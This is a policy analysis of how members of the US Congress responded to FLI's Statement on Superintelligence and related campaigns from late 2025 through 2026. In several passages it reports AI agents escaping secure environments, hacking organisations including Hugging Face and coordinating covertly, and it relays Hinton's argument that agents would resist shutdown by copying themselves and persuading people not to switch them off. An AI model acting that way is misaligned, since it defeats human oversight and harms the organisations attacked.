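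The mixture was also easy to mock. Gizmodo began by calling the signatories "a ragtag group of public figures", and Futurism's *Steves Unite* joked about Bannon appearing alongside Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple. Even coverage for people who work in politics put royalty first. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), which ran on its government news site, named Harry and Meghan before Bannon and Hinton in its first sentence. Semafor illustrated its item with Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Bannon. A congressional aide who skimmed this coverage could reasonably have taken the statement for celebrity news.

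On the other hand, the same aide might never have seen a statement signed only by computer scientists and retired officials. Harry's signature probably made the statement seem somewhat less serious but drew some attention to it, and there is no good way to tell which effect was larger in Congress.

Some of the political signatories could also put members off. In October 2021 the House voted to hold Bannon in contempt of Congress for defying a subpoena from the committee investigating the attack on the Capitol, and every Democrat who voted supported the motion. Rice withdrew from consideration for secretary of state in 2012 after Republican senators opposed her. The hope behind a mixed list is that members will notice a signatory they trust, but they may instead notice one they strongly dislike.

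The signatories agreed on little beyond the sentence they signed, which is a more serious weakness for anyone drafting a bill. Moore considered superintelligence "completely unnecessary", which suggests he would be content with a permanent ban. Wolfsthal wanted proof that the technology could be controlled before anyone released it, while Kim asked for moral parameters. Each could back a different bill and say, with some justification, that it was what he had signed up for. That flexibility helped FLI gather signatures, but it also meant that a member of Congress couldn't assume the whole coalition would support any particular proposal.

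Another letter had a documented effect in Congress. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The Office of Rep. Whitesides announced a House bill on monitoring self-improving AI, co-led by the Republican Pat Harrigan, and said that the bill "responds directly" to the employees' statement. On 4 August, the New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer said that he supported the letter, though he did not sign it, according to his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

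One explanation is that members trust warnings from the people building the technology more than warnings from broadcasters and retired officials. FLI's list included some researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but not the heads of those companies. Another is that events had changed. Gottheimer began with recent incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped their secure environments and hacked real organisations, and no such incidents were known in October 2025.

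## The first weeks: what members and staff said, October to November 2025

FLI's statement got a much quieter reception in Congress than the employees' letter did the following summer. Don Beyer, the Virginia Democrat who co-chairs the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, seems to be the only sitting member who responded to it in public between 22 October and the end of November 2025. Several senators talked about AI in those weeks, one of them on stage with a signatory, but there is no sign that any of them mentioned the statement.

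### Beyer's response

Mowshowitz quoted Beyer as saying that people would not get the benefits of AI unless they accounted for the risks, and that policymakers, like developers, "must consider the potential danger" of superintelligence that "these leading thinkers" had raised. The exact date and place of the comment are uncertain, but it was probably a social media post. It probably dates from the first few days, because Mowshowitz wrote when the statement had about half the signatures that FLI reported in its October newsletter.

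Beyer accepted that superintelligence was a proper subject for lawmakers while a White House adviser was calling the statement a "Stop AI" letter. He also treated the signatories as worth listening to, though he presumably meant Hinton and Bengio, not Bannon, by "leading thinkers".

But Beyer didn't mention a prohibition or either of the conditions for lifting one. His word "consider" is weak, since a committee could consider the danger at a hearing, decide it was remote and do nothing more. He seems to be responding to the statement's context paragraph rather than to its call for a prohibition. That paragraph opens with the "health and prosperity" that AI tools may bring and then turns to the dangers, and Beyer's comment likewise moves from "life, health, and prosperity" to the risks. If the resemblance is not a coincidence, Beyer or an aide had read the whole text, and he responded to the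 part he agreed with.

Beyer's comment passes two of the three tests for a changed position, since it came after the statement and credited the signatories, but it fails the other because he didn't ask for anything new. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a January 2026 survey whose author had an AI model look up every member's public remarks, quotes him making much the same argument. As long as thoughtful people like Hinton worry about the end of humanity, he said, "I don't think we can afford to ignore that." The survey doesn't date the remark, so it can't prove that he already thought this in October.

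Beyer could be much blunter about a policy he had made up his mind on. On 11 December, his office's press release, *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response To Trump's AI Order* (2025), called President Trump's executive order against state AI laws "a terrible idea". When Gottheimer endorsed the employees' letter in 2026, his office put out a release with the words "I support". Nothing comparable from Beyer about FLI's statement has surfaced.

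### Senators who were talking about other AI problems

Hawley, Blumenthal and Murphy had an obvious chance to bring up the statement on 28 October, when they launched the GUARD Act at a press conference with Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. According to Blumenthal's office, in *Blumenthal and Murphy Cosponsor Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*, the bill would ban AI companions for minors, require companions to disclose that they are not human and have no professional credentials, and create crimes for companies that knowingly offer minors companions that solicit or produce sexual content.

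Senator Chris Murphy's quoted remarks are also about chatbots, not superintelligence. In his office's release, *Murphy, Blumenthal, Hawley, Britt Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children From AI Chatbots*, he said, "You can't overstate the harm these AI companion chatbots pose to our kids," and added that nearly 70% of teenagers were turning to chatbots in place of friends.

Hawley and Blumenthal also had a reason to mention the statement, because their month-old testing bill would have had the Energy Department draw up options for preventing superintelligence. But they were standing beside bereaved parents, and a digression about technology that doesn't exist yet would have been badly out of place.

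Other senators were thinking about China. On 6 November Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, led a resolution on preserving American dominance in AI. *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America's artificial intelligence dominance* (2025), the announcement by Coons's office, quotes him as saying that the country's prosperity and safety rest on "our ability to win the AI race". Many signatories of the statement would have answered that the race was itself the danger. But a senator could consistently have backed the resolution and opposed superintelligence, as Tegmark also wanted America to build useful AI tools quickly.

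The *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025) reports that on 19 November Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced a bill on the security of advanced AI. The bill would direct the National Security Agency to write guidance on finding weaknesses in AI technologies and their supply chain. Such guidance may protect a powerful system from foreign spies, but it does not address whether anyone should build the system.

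### Sanders and Hinton at Georgetown

Senator Bernie Sanders came closest to addressing the statement's subject. On 18 November he interviewed Hinton at Georgetown University, less than four weeks after Hinton had signed. An advisory from Sanders's office, *Sanders and 'Godfather of AI' to Discuss the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, presented the event as a discussion of what AI and robotics would do to the country, the world economy and the working class. It also cited his October report, which warned that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade.

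Speaking to students about AI that evening, Sanders said the struggle was over "who controls it and who benefits from it", and that billionaires such as Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos were not staying up at night worrying about working people. When he asked who was worried about AI's impact, almost every hand went up, according to the McCourt School of Public Policy's *AI* (2025).

Hinton did talk about losing control. The Hoya's *Bernie Sanders, Nobel Laureate Warn Against AI Misuse, Potential Threats to Democracy* gives his argument. He said that an AI agent that can set its own sub-goals will make survival one of them, and will try to copy itself to other systems when people try to turn it off. It will also seek more control, as politicians do, because control helps with almost any goal. And because it will be more persuasive than people, he argued, it will be able to talk whoever controls the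 off switch out of using it.

Sanders and Hinton were using "control" in different senses. Sanders was asking which people would control AI, while Hinton doubted that anyone could. Their worries overlapped, though, because Hinton also pointed out that an AI as smart as people could do any job that displaced workers might move into. For a senator who cared mainly about jobs, superintelligence would be the extreme case of a problem he was already working on.

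"We don't have all of the answers," Sanders said, and he complained that Congress and the media were not having the discussion the country needed. The Hoya noted that he had called for the government to break up OpenAI. That would change who owned the technology, but each of the resulting companies could keep developing it.

None of the three written accounts of the event, including The Georgetown Voice's *Do you think that is what Mr. Musk and Mr. Bezos had* (2025), mentions FLI's statement or a proposal by Sanders to ban anything. The accounts summarize a long conversation, so they may have omitted a passing reference that would appear in the full recording the university posted. A call for a ban by such a famous senator would probably have made the headline.

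### Members with no known response

No response has surfaced from Ted Lieu, Raja Krishnamoorthi, Jill Tokuda, Nathaniel Moran or Ted Cruz, or from two Republicans with an interest in federal AI law, Representative Jay Obernolte of California and Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming.

The press coverage doesn't mention any response from a sitting member of Congress. *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien 2025), the Associated Press report from release day, quotes Tegmark and several signatories but no member. Semafor's short item that evening doesn't quote one either. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter summarized the debate on X, naming Dean Ball and Scott Alexander. The only congressional business in that issue was a bill by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, to give American companies priority access to AI chips. FLI's own newsletter named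 no sitting member.

These sources would probably have picked up an endorsement, but they could easily have missed a short post like Beyer's. These seven members therefore probably said nothing, but confirming that would mean going through each member's posts, newsletters and local interviews from those weeks. *What Washington Says About AGI*, which was not written to track responses to this statement, illustrates the views of Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda with remarks that match what they said at the June hearing. That is consistent with their having said nothing more memorable in the autumn.

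No Senate floor speech mentioning the statement has come to light, though one would be easy to overlook. The Senate's part of the Congressional Record (2025) starts at page 7757 on 28 October and had reached page 8249 by 20 November. Those nearly 500 pages include statements that senators submitted without reading them aloud. Sanders did give a floor speech on AI, but Congressional Record (2026) dates it to 25 February 2026.

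One hearing where the statement might naturally have come up took place six weeks before FLI published it. A Senate Commerce subcommittee that includes Lummis and Marsha Blackburn discussed the White House's AI Action Plan on 10 September, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-284* (2025).

### Congressional staff

There is no documented briefing, meeting or reaction by congressional staff about the statement. This is only weak evidence that none took place. Aides write memos and draft comments for members, but they rarely speak publicly in their own names. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to Congress, so a journalist can't use it to request an aide's emails. Lobbyists must disclose which chamber they contacted and on which issues, but not which aides they met or what documents they gave them.

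Privately funded travel is an exception. The House Committee on Ethics has members and employees fill in forms for such trips, and the sponsor must list what it spent on lodging and meals. There should be a form if an advocacy group had flown aides to a weekend retreat on superintelligence, but there would be no record if someone from FLI had met the same aides for coffee near the Capitol.

Many offices may also have had nobody with the expertise to judge the statement. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress, says that members and aides rarely work at "the bleeding edge" of science or technology. Congress once had an Office of Technology Assessment for such questions but stopped funding it in 1995.

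### Why the reception was so quiet

The obvious possible explanation is the government shutdown, which lasted from 1 October to 12 November and so covered the first three weeks after the statement came out. The House held no votes and met only for brief formal sessions until the evening of 12 November, when it passed the funding bill that ended the shutdown. The Congressional Record (2025) for 5 November, for example, shows that the House was not in session and would next meet two days later. Members were at home or arguing about the budget, and House committees had little opportunity to hold hearings.

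But members can post a short statement online while the House is away, as Beyer did. The Senate kept sitting, and senators launched the GUARD Act and the Coons-Cotton resolution during the shutdown. If the shutdown had only delayed responses, some should have appeared after 12 November, but apparently none did. By then the statement was three weeks old, which is old news for a busy press office. The shutdown therefore helps explain why there were no House hearings, but not why so few members commented.

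Another explanation is that members had no bill to support. The closest one was the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill, which was not a ban. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, called it "a great first step". But MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* also says that the bill would not by itself prevent the premature development of superintelligence. A member who endorsed the statement would soon have faced questions about how the ban would work, with no legislative text to point to.

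This probably made some members cautious. But politicians often comment on issues without a bill, and Lieu had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk without one. The explanation also doesn't fit Hawley and Blumenthal well, because they did have a bill. It was in a committee whose chair had other plans, and they could easily have cited the petition's tens of thousands of signatures in support of it.

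The members best placed to write a federal AI law were focused on preempting state laws. Cruz had been trying for months to limit state AI laws, and Republican leaders took up preemption again in November. "I'm normally a states' rights girl," Lummis says in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, but she went along with preemption because she considered AI a matter of interstate commerce. Obernolte has been a leader in drafting a national framework, though the best evidence of that work comes from after Trump's order in December. Lack of time probably did not keep any of them from supporting the statement. Cruz wanted lighter regulation and would presumably have rejected a prohibition anyway. He may have seen no need to attack an idea that none of his colleagues had taken up.

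The remaining possibility is that hardly anyone in Congress was paying attention, as Beyer believed. At a Punchbowl News conference in Washington in 2026, he guessed that "maybe 25" of about 430 House members were seriously following AI policy. According to MeriTalk, he added that the others were serious people without technical backgrounds. His guess amounts to about 6% of the House and covers all AI policy, including privacy and state laws. Presumably fewer members were following the debate about superintelligence.

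*What Washington Says About AGI* supports the same conclusion. Its author found no substantial remarks about AI from 151 members of Congress, more than a quarter of the total. The paper lists only 21 members who take AGI seriously, and it describes seven of them as showing little or no concern about safety, mostly because they focus on the race with China. The author warns that the scores are noisy, and the survey includes remarks that members made after the statement. Still, it suggests that the statement's natural audience in Congress was roughly 14 members.

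Inattention can therefore explain why about 500 members were silent, but not why the other 13 or so were. Hawley, Blumenthal, Murphy and Sanders, all in that smaller group, spoke publicly about AI within four weeks of the statement. They may have missed it or had more urgent things to say. It is also quite possible that they read it and didn't want a prohibition, or at least not yet. Beyer worried about superintelligence more openly than nearly anyone else in the House, but at the same conference he called himself an "AI optimist".

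## Signatories in the fight over state AI laws and the declaration of March 2026

In mid-November 2025, about four weeks after FLI published the statement, Republican leaders in the House turned to a more urgent AI question, whether to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the majority leader, wanted to do so, though the Senate had rejected the idea 99–1 in July. Steve Bannon and dozens of Democrats in Congress soon opposed it, so the fight is a useful test of whether FLI's list of signatories could lead to a coalition of legislators.

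It is an imperfect test, because defending state AI laws is different from calling for a ban on superintelligence. A member could support both preemption and a national ban, because a ban would be the kind of single federal rule that supporters of preemption say they want.

### Preemption in the defence bill

Scalise wanted to use the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) to override state AI laws. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, so leaders like to attach unrelated measures to it. Members who dislike one of those measures must then decide whether to oppose the whole defence bill. President Trump backed the idea on 18 November, when he called for one federal standard in place of fifty state ones.

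Republicans disagreed among themselves. Josh Hawley, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida opposed the plan, mostly on the grounds of states' rights and the power of technology companies. MacKenzie, in *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, reported that state lawmakers from 43 states had written to Congress against it. His party breakdown adds up to 280 rather than 290, but more than a third of the signers were Republicans on either count. The signers wrote about children's safety online, AI scams aimed at older people and the effects on workers.

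On 26 November, 81 House Democrats, including Don Beyer, Ted Lieu, Ro Khanna and Greg Casar, wrote to the leaders of both chambers (Rep. Matsui's office, 2025). They accused the plan's supporters of trying to "quietly jam through" an idea that Congress had already rejected. They argued that states are closest to the people already harmed by deepfakes, scams and biased automated systems, and mentioned a 16-year-old whose suicide a chatbot had reportedly encouraged. The closest they came to the subject of FLI's statement was praising a new California law that sets transparency and safety requirements for the largest AI companies. They did not mention the statement, superintelligence or loss of control.

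Nine House Democrats sent a separate letter on 3 December, which Rep. Ross's office (2025) published. They wrote only about harm to women and girls, and cited an estimate that 95% of deepfakes are non-consensual pornography. One of the nine was Jill Tokuda, who in June had called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats facing the country. Evidently, either she or her co-signers did not think superintelligence belonged in this argument.

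Bannon attacked the plan on *War Room* as a gift to technology companies at the expense of Trump's voters. He had also used the programme to attack the first moratorium in June, about four months before he signed the statement.

In early December, Scalise gave up on adding preemption to the NDAA. He said the bill was not the best place for it and that Republicans would look for another. The compromise bill that leaders published a few days later left preemption out. The Senate was probably the main obstacle, since a defence bill needs 60 votes there and Republicans held only 53 seats.

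Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order signed on 11 December, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with listed laws could lose some federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the laws would stay in force unless a court struck them down or Congress overrode them. In the same order, he asked White House advisers to draft a federal law that would override many state rules but leave states' child-safety laws alone, apparently because of the objections about children.

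Representative Don Beyer said in a statement that the order probably violated the 10th Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution doesn't give to the federal government. He also argued that blocking state laws would make Congress less likely to act, and called this the order's "unstated goal". He said he was looking at possible legislation with members of both parties, but did not mention superintelligence.

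### Whether the statement contributed

The statement probably did very little to defeat preemption. Matsui's group wanted to show that the public agreed with them, but instead of FLI's poll, which was less than two months old, they cited a Gallup survey in which 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security. They listed as allies the attorneys general, Republican governors and advocacy groups who had opposed the moratorium in the summer, so they had little need for a petition about technology that doesn't exist yet.

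The July vote also offers a rough comparison, because much the same mix of Democrats, populist Republicans, governors and parents had defeated much the same idea before FLI published anything about a prohibition. The statement may have introduced a few conservatives to AI safety groups they then worked with in November, but no evidence of this has surfaced, and Bannon had already made up his mind about preemption.

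The fight over preemption may instead have influenced FLI. Preemption's two defeats showed that unions, bereaved parents and religious conservatives could beat the AI industry in Washington, at least when they argued about existing harms. FLI's next project gave such people a much larger part.

### The New Orleans meeting and the advertising campaign

In January 2026 FLI brought about 90 people to a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. They did not know who else had been invited until they walked into the room, according to a Verge report that appears in the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The report dates the meeting to early January, but FLI's copy of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which came out of the meeting, dates it to 26–28 January. FLI's dates are more likely to be right because it hosted the meeting.

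The participant list on an event page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* includes the technology editor of *War Room*, two people from the conservative Heritage Foundation, a manager from the AFL-CIO's technology institute and several parents who had lost children. It includes no sitting member of Congress, though the alphabetical list stops at "Tan" and probably leaves a few people out. Some former congressional aides were there, including Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI, who had worked for Senators Michael Bennet and Mark Warner, and Shana Mansbach of the non-profit Fathom, who had worked for Nancy Pelosi.

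Superintelligence was only part of the agenda. In *Keep the Future Human*, an account for the G20 Interfaith Forum, Richardson says that FLI's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, opened by attacking what he called a "race to replace" people. He argued that controlled AI may give its owners power, while superintelligence would tend to take power for itself. The discussions that followed covered wealth, human dignity, privacy and the addictive design of digital platforms. Aguirre also told the guests that 95% of both Democrats and Republicans want AI regulated. In October, Max Tegmark had used the same number for a different claim, the share of Americans who don't want a race to superintelligence.

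FLI's advertisements did not ask for a prohibition either. They celebrated the hands that built America and called for common-sense safety standards. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced on 9 February that FLI could spend up to $8 million on the campaign, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Cardinal & Pine (2026) reported that FLI spent $1.2 million in North Carolina to persuade state lawmakers that they were running out of time to regulate the industry. The announcement named no member of Congress, and no member is known to have replied to it.

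All five states had a US Senate seat up for election in November 2026, and in four of them the incumbent was retiring. FLI clearly had the elections in mind, since it complained in the announcement about political groups that wanted to elect candidates chosen by Silicon Valley. The ads may have been meant partly for whoever would replace the retiring senators. FLI's *Media room* lists a response to the Senate results, dated 5 November and titled "The pro-human movement is winning". Even if the title is right, new senators don't take office until January 2027, so they had no part in how Congress received the statement during its first year.

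### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

FLI published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* on 4 March 2026. One of its 33 principles repeats the demand of October 2025 almost word for word. But the statement would keep the prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it *will* be done safely and controllably, while the declaration requires them to agree only that it *can* be. The difference may matter because scientists might well decide that a careful laboratory could build superintelligence safely while expecting the actual companies to cut corners. That would satisfy the declaration's condition but not the statement's.

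Another, stricter principle would ban AI systems designed so that they can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction, with no conditions for lifting the ban. It could apply long before anyone builds superintelligence. At the New Orleans meeting, Aguirre had said that Anthropic's Claude could already write and improve its own code, so a lawyer might have to decide how much of that counts as autonomous self-improvement.

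FLI did little to publicise the superintelligence clause. The release *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) highlighted the principles on legal personhood for AI, labels for AI-generated content and criminal liability for executives, but did not mention superintelligence. Polling may explain the omission. The release reports 83% support for keeping humanity in control of AI, while a smaller majority, 69% of voters in the poll displayed with the declaration, wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe.

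Endorsing the declaration is weaker evidence of support for a ban than signing the statement, since people could sign the declaration because of its other 32 principles. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the country's largest union federation, worded its endorsement carefully. It supported "the spirit of the Principles" and endorsed the five general headings, then added eight labour demands of its own, none of them about superintelligence.

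Bannon, Glenn Beck, Susan Rice, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim endorsed the declaration, as they had the statement. By late November 2026, 908 people and 313 organisations had endorsed it. One new endorser was Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who went on to run Microsoft's AI division. His endorsement might reassure a member of Congress who worried that the whole industry would oppose a prohibition.

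FLI did not name any sitting member of Congress among the endorsers, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) implied that Bernie Sanders was one. It quoted Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, as saying this was the only issue on which Bannon, Ralph Nader, Beck and Sanders were "fighting for the same thing", and it described the people he listed as recent endorsers of the declaration. Bannon, Nader and Beck had endorsed it, but Sanders probably had not. FLI's release lists the other three but not him, as does the declaration's front page months later, and a press office is very unlikely to overlook a famous senator. Cumming may have meant only that Sanders was campaigning on AI. Progressive Democrats of America, a group that had urged Sanders to run for president, did endorse the declaration.

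No member of Congress is known to have responded to the declaration that week. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) mentions criticism from FLI's opponents in Silicon Valley and the White House, who said its campaigns would slow innovation and help China. The clearest official support came from Governor DeSantis of Florida. FLI announced on 9 March that he had told state agencies to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. Like the opponents of preemption, he was concerned with harm that chatbots were already doing.

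### The Pro-Human Assembly

Members of Congress did attend the all-day Pro-Human Assembly that FLI held at a Washington hotel on 15 September 2026. But by then they had good reasons to attend that were unrelated to the Statement on Superintelligence. OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development just days before the event.

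At least four sitting members spoke: Sanders, Casar, the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan and the Texas Republican Chip Roy. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) also lists Richard Blumenthal, Marsha Blackburn, Beyer and the Illinois Democrat Bill Foster as scheduled speakers, but does not report anything they said.

Casar and Sanders both called for a ban. Casar said that if a company built planes that did not respond to their pilots, the government would not let those planes fly. He argued that American safeguards would also slow dangerous development in China, because Chinese models depend on American technology. Sanders wanted a pause on advanced AI until a new regulator had rules in place, and "a complete ban on artificial superintelligence". A week later they published their bill.

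Casar also admitted that he had "at points held back, for fear of sounding alarmist", which makes his earlier record harder to interpret. In November he had signed Matsui's letter, which stressed support for innovation and did not mention superintelligence. If he already feared superintelligence then, he changed what he was willing to say in public more than what he believed. A statement signed by Nobel laureates and a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs could help overcome such reluctance. But neither Casar nor Sanders is reported to have credited it at the Assembly, even though FLI was their host.

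Roy's reported remarks sound closer to those of the evangelical signatories. According to The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026), he told the audience that "the dignity of work matters" and that God had given people dominion over the planet, so technology should be a tool for them. His main worry was unemployment. It was new for a Republican to speak on FLI's stage, but none of his quoted remarks supports a prohibition.

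Trahan spent most of her time talking about philosophy, then promoted a bill she had introduced with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* reported that she presented the bill as an easy first step in "a long sequence of small correct decisions".

Election spending gives members a reason to prefer her approach. Leading the Future, a political group funded by the AI industry, had spent millions to defeat Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who championed AI regulation and ran for Congress that year. Bores also spoke at the Assembly. In August, the group had said that Trahan and Obernolte deserved "particular credit" for working across party lines, though it had not endorsed their bill. A member who compared the group's treatment of Bores with its praise for Trahan and Obernolte could easily conclude that modest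 legislation was politically safer.

Bannon and Sanders appeared back to back. Both attacked the power of oligarchs, but they disagreed sharply about China. Sanders wanted Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to negotiate an AI treaty, which he compared to Ronald Reagan's nuclear agreement with Mikhail Gorbachev. Bannon wanted to quarantine the whole American AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party, stop training Chinese students in technology and expel Chinese-owned companies. The New Republic described an awkward silence in the room.

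China was also the Republican leadership's main argument against acting at all. Speaker Mike Johnson, who largely controls which bills reach the House floor, had told CNN that weekend, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us." He meant a halt to AI development, whereas in 2025 "moratorium" had referred to a halt to state AI laws. WKNO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) reported that he supported some guardrails but thought companies should be responsible for policing safety. A Republican who defied him over superintelligence would need an answer on China, and Sanders's answer was a treaty that a follower of Bannon might well reject.

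### The letter of 16 September

The day after the Assembly, ten House members from both parties made a different demand, urging their leaders to pass AI legislation quickly. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, named her and Beyer as the leaders. According to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*, the ten described the attack on Hugging Face as a turning point and asked for stronger oversight, security and transparency. The signers included three Republicans, Obernolte, Scott Franklin of Florida and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania. Casar and Roy did not sign.

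Six of the seven Democrats had also signed Matsui's letter against preemption, while Obernolte had supported preemption. After the Hugging Face attack, these members could agree that Congress should do something about advanced AI. They did not agree on prohibiting it, and a member could join them without taking a position on superintelligence.

Some of FLI's allies outside Congress were just as cautious. Parikh, the former Senate aide who went to New Orleans, was policy director of the Alliance for Secure AI. When Sanders and Casar published their bill on 23 September, the Alliance's chief executive said they deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously. But he did not endorse the ban, and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that he wanted "a more measured approach".

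## Members' positions after the statement: Hawley, Blumenthal, Beyer and others

Most members who had taken an interest in superintelligence before the statement also favoured measures short of a ban, though Ro Khanna came to support one. By early December 2026 several had asked for shutdown powers, compulsory incident reports or criminal liability for AI companies. Many of these demands meet two of the three tests for a changed position, because they were new for the member and came after 22 October 2025. As far as the public record shows, they do not meet the third, a link to the statement. Members cited AI agents that had hacked other organisations, warnings from AI companies' staff and a surprise decision by the Trump administration, but did not credit the statement or its signatories.

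### Hawley, Blumenthal and Murphy

The Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill was still waiting for a vote almost a year after its introduction. In the spring of 2026, Hawley told Raw Story that the bill was "pretty modest" but that the government needed some way to track the national security risks. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that by mid-September Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote. They wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubts about the havoc such agents could cause, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

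No vote seems to have followed. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and the senators would then have to reintroduce it. Its chances may be better in the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so Ted Cruz will no longer chair the committee that has held the bill since September 2025.

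The senators' letter asked for a vote on a bill that predates the statement, but their argument for it had changed. In 2025 they had spoken generally about national security and unsafe products, and now they could cite real attacks. Blumenthal wrote separately to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to ask about reports that the company's agents had used public websites to coordinate, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). His position is therefore much the same as before the statement, but more urgent.

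Hawley went further on 9 September, when he told Altman that a Senate subcommittee he chaired was investigating the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The subcommittee deals mainly with disaster management, but Hawley could use it without asking Cruz, who ran the committee responsible for AI policy. Hawley held a hearing there on 30 September. No published findings from the inquiry have come to light.

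At the hearing Hawley described AI agents as products. He said that if a company makes one recklessly and it crashes a hospital emergency room, the people who made it should be responsible. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. He was suspicious of the executives who said it did, because he thought they also wanted to be exempt from antitrust law and to help write their own rules. He wanted to hold companies accountable "rather than all of this talk about the end of the world".

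Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) described his stance as at odds with much of his party and the White House. Two Republican colleagues at the hearing, Joni Ernst of Iowa and Rick Scott of Florida, stressed competition instead. Ernst acknowledged the concerns about AI but said the country must keep innovating to avoid falling behind China.

The next day Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (Dickinson Wright 2026) calls it the AI Agent Accountability Act. Hawley had outlined the idea in a newspaper article that week. Developers would be liable for recklessly designing an agent, and users for recklessly deploying one. Prosecutors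 could also charge a company that knew its agents could commit crimes and failed to build reasonable safeguards.

This was a new demand for both senators, but it is further from what the statement called for than the testing bill was. Liability applies after something has gone wrong, though fear of it may make companies more careful beforehand. Even Dean Ball, who favours lawsuits over licensing, granted that lawsuits do little about the most extreme risks. Courts might no longer exist if a company permanently lost control of a superintelligence.

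Murphy's own explanation for the bill is unknown. Three weeks earlier, he had joined other Democrats in calling for AI rules after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. The Korea Times mentions Murphy as a possible presidential candidate for 2028, and a potential run may have given him another reason to speak up.

Members who rarely joined debates about AI responded to Coxon's resignation. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, said in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* that most politicians had never "actually heard from a researcher". He was exaggerating, because AI researchers had been testifying in Congress for years. But if he was roughly right, most members had not noticed the many researchers who signed FLI's statement eleven months earlier.

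### The June restrictions on Anthropic's models

The Trump administration had already given Congress a reason to act in June 2026, when it imposed an export ban on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic then suspended access to both models for all users. According to the news report *White House's Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate*, the ban came two weeks after Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for government vetting 30 days before release.

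Some members took the ban as evidence that the models were dangerous. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked why companies could release models without testing if "even this" administration saw a security risk. Josh Gottheimer said he would support a law requiring government review. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, thought everybody was coming to accept "some type of government oversight", but admitted that members were still struggling over what type.

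Other members were more bothered by how the administration had acted. Lori Trahan wrote that such a consequential decision should not depend on "a single directive issued at 5 pm on a Friday". Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, accused the administration of picking winners and losers. A member could agree with both, and want a federal law, without thinking Anthropic's models were dangerous.

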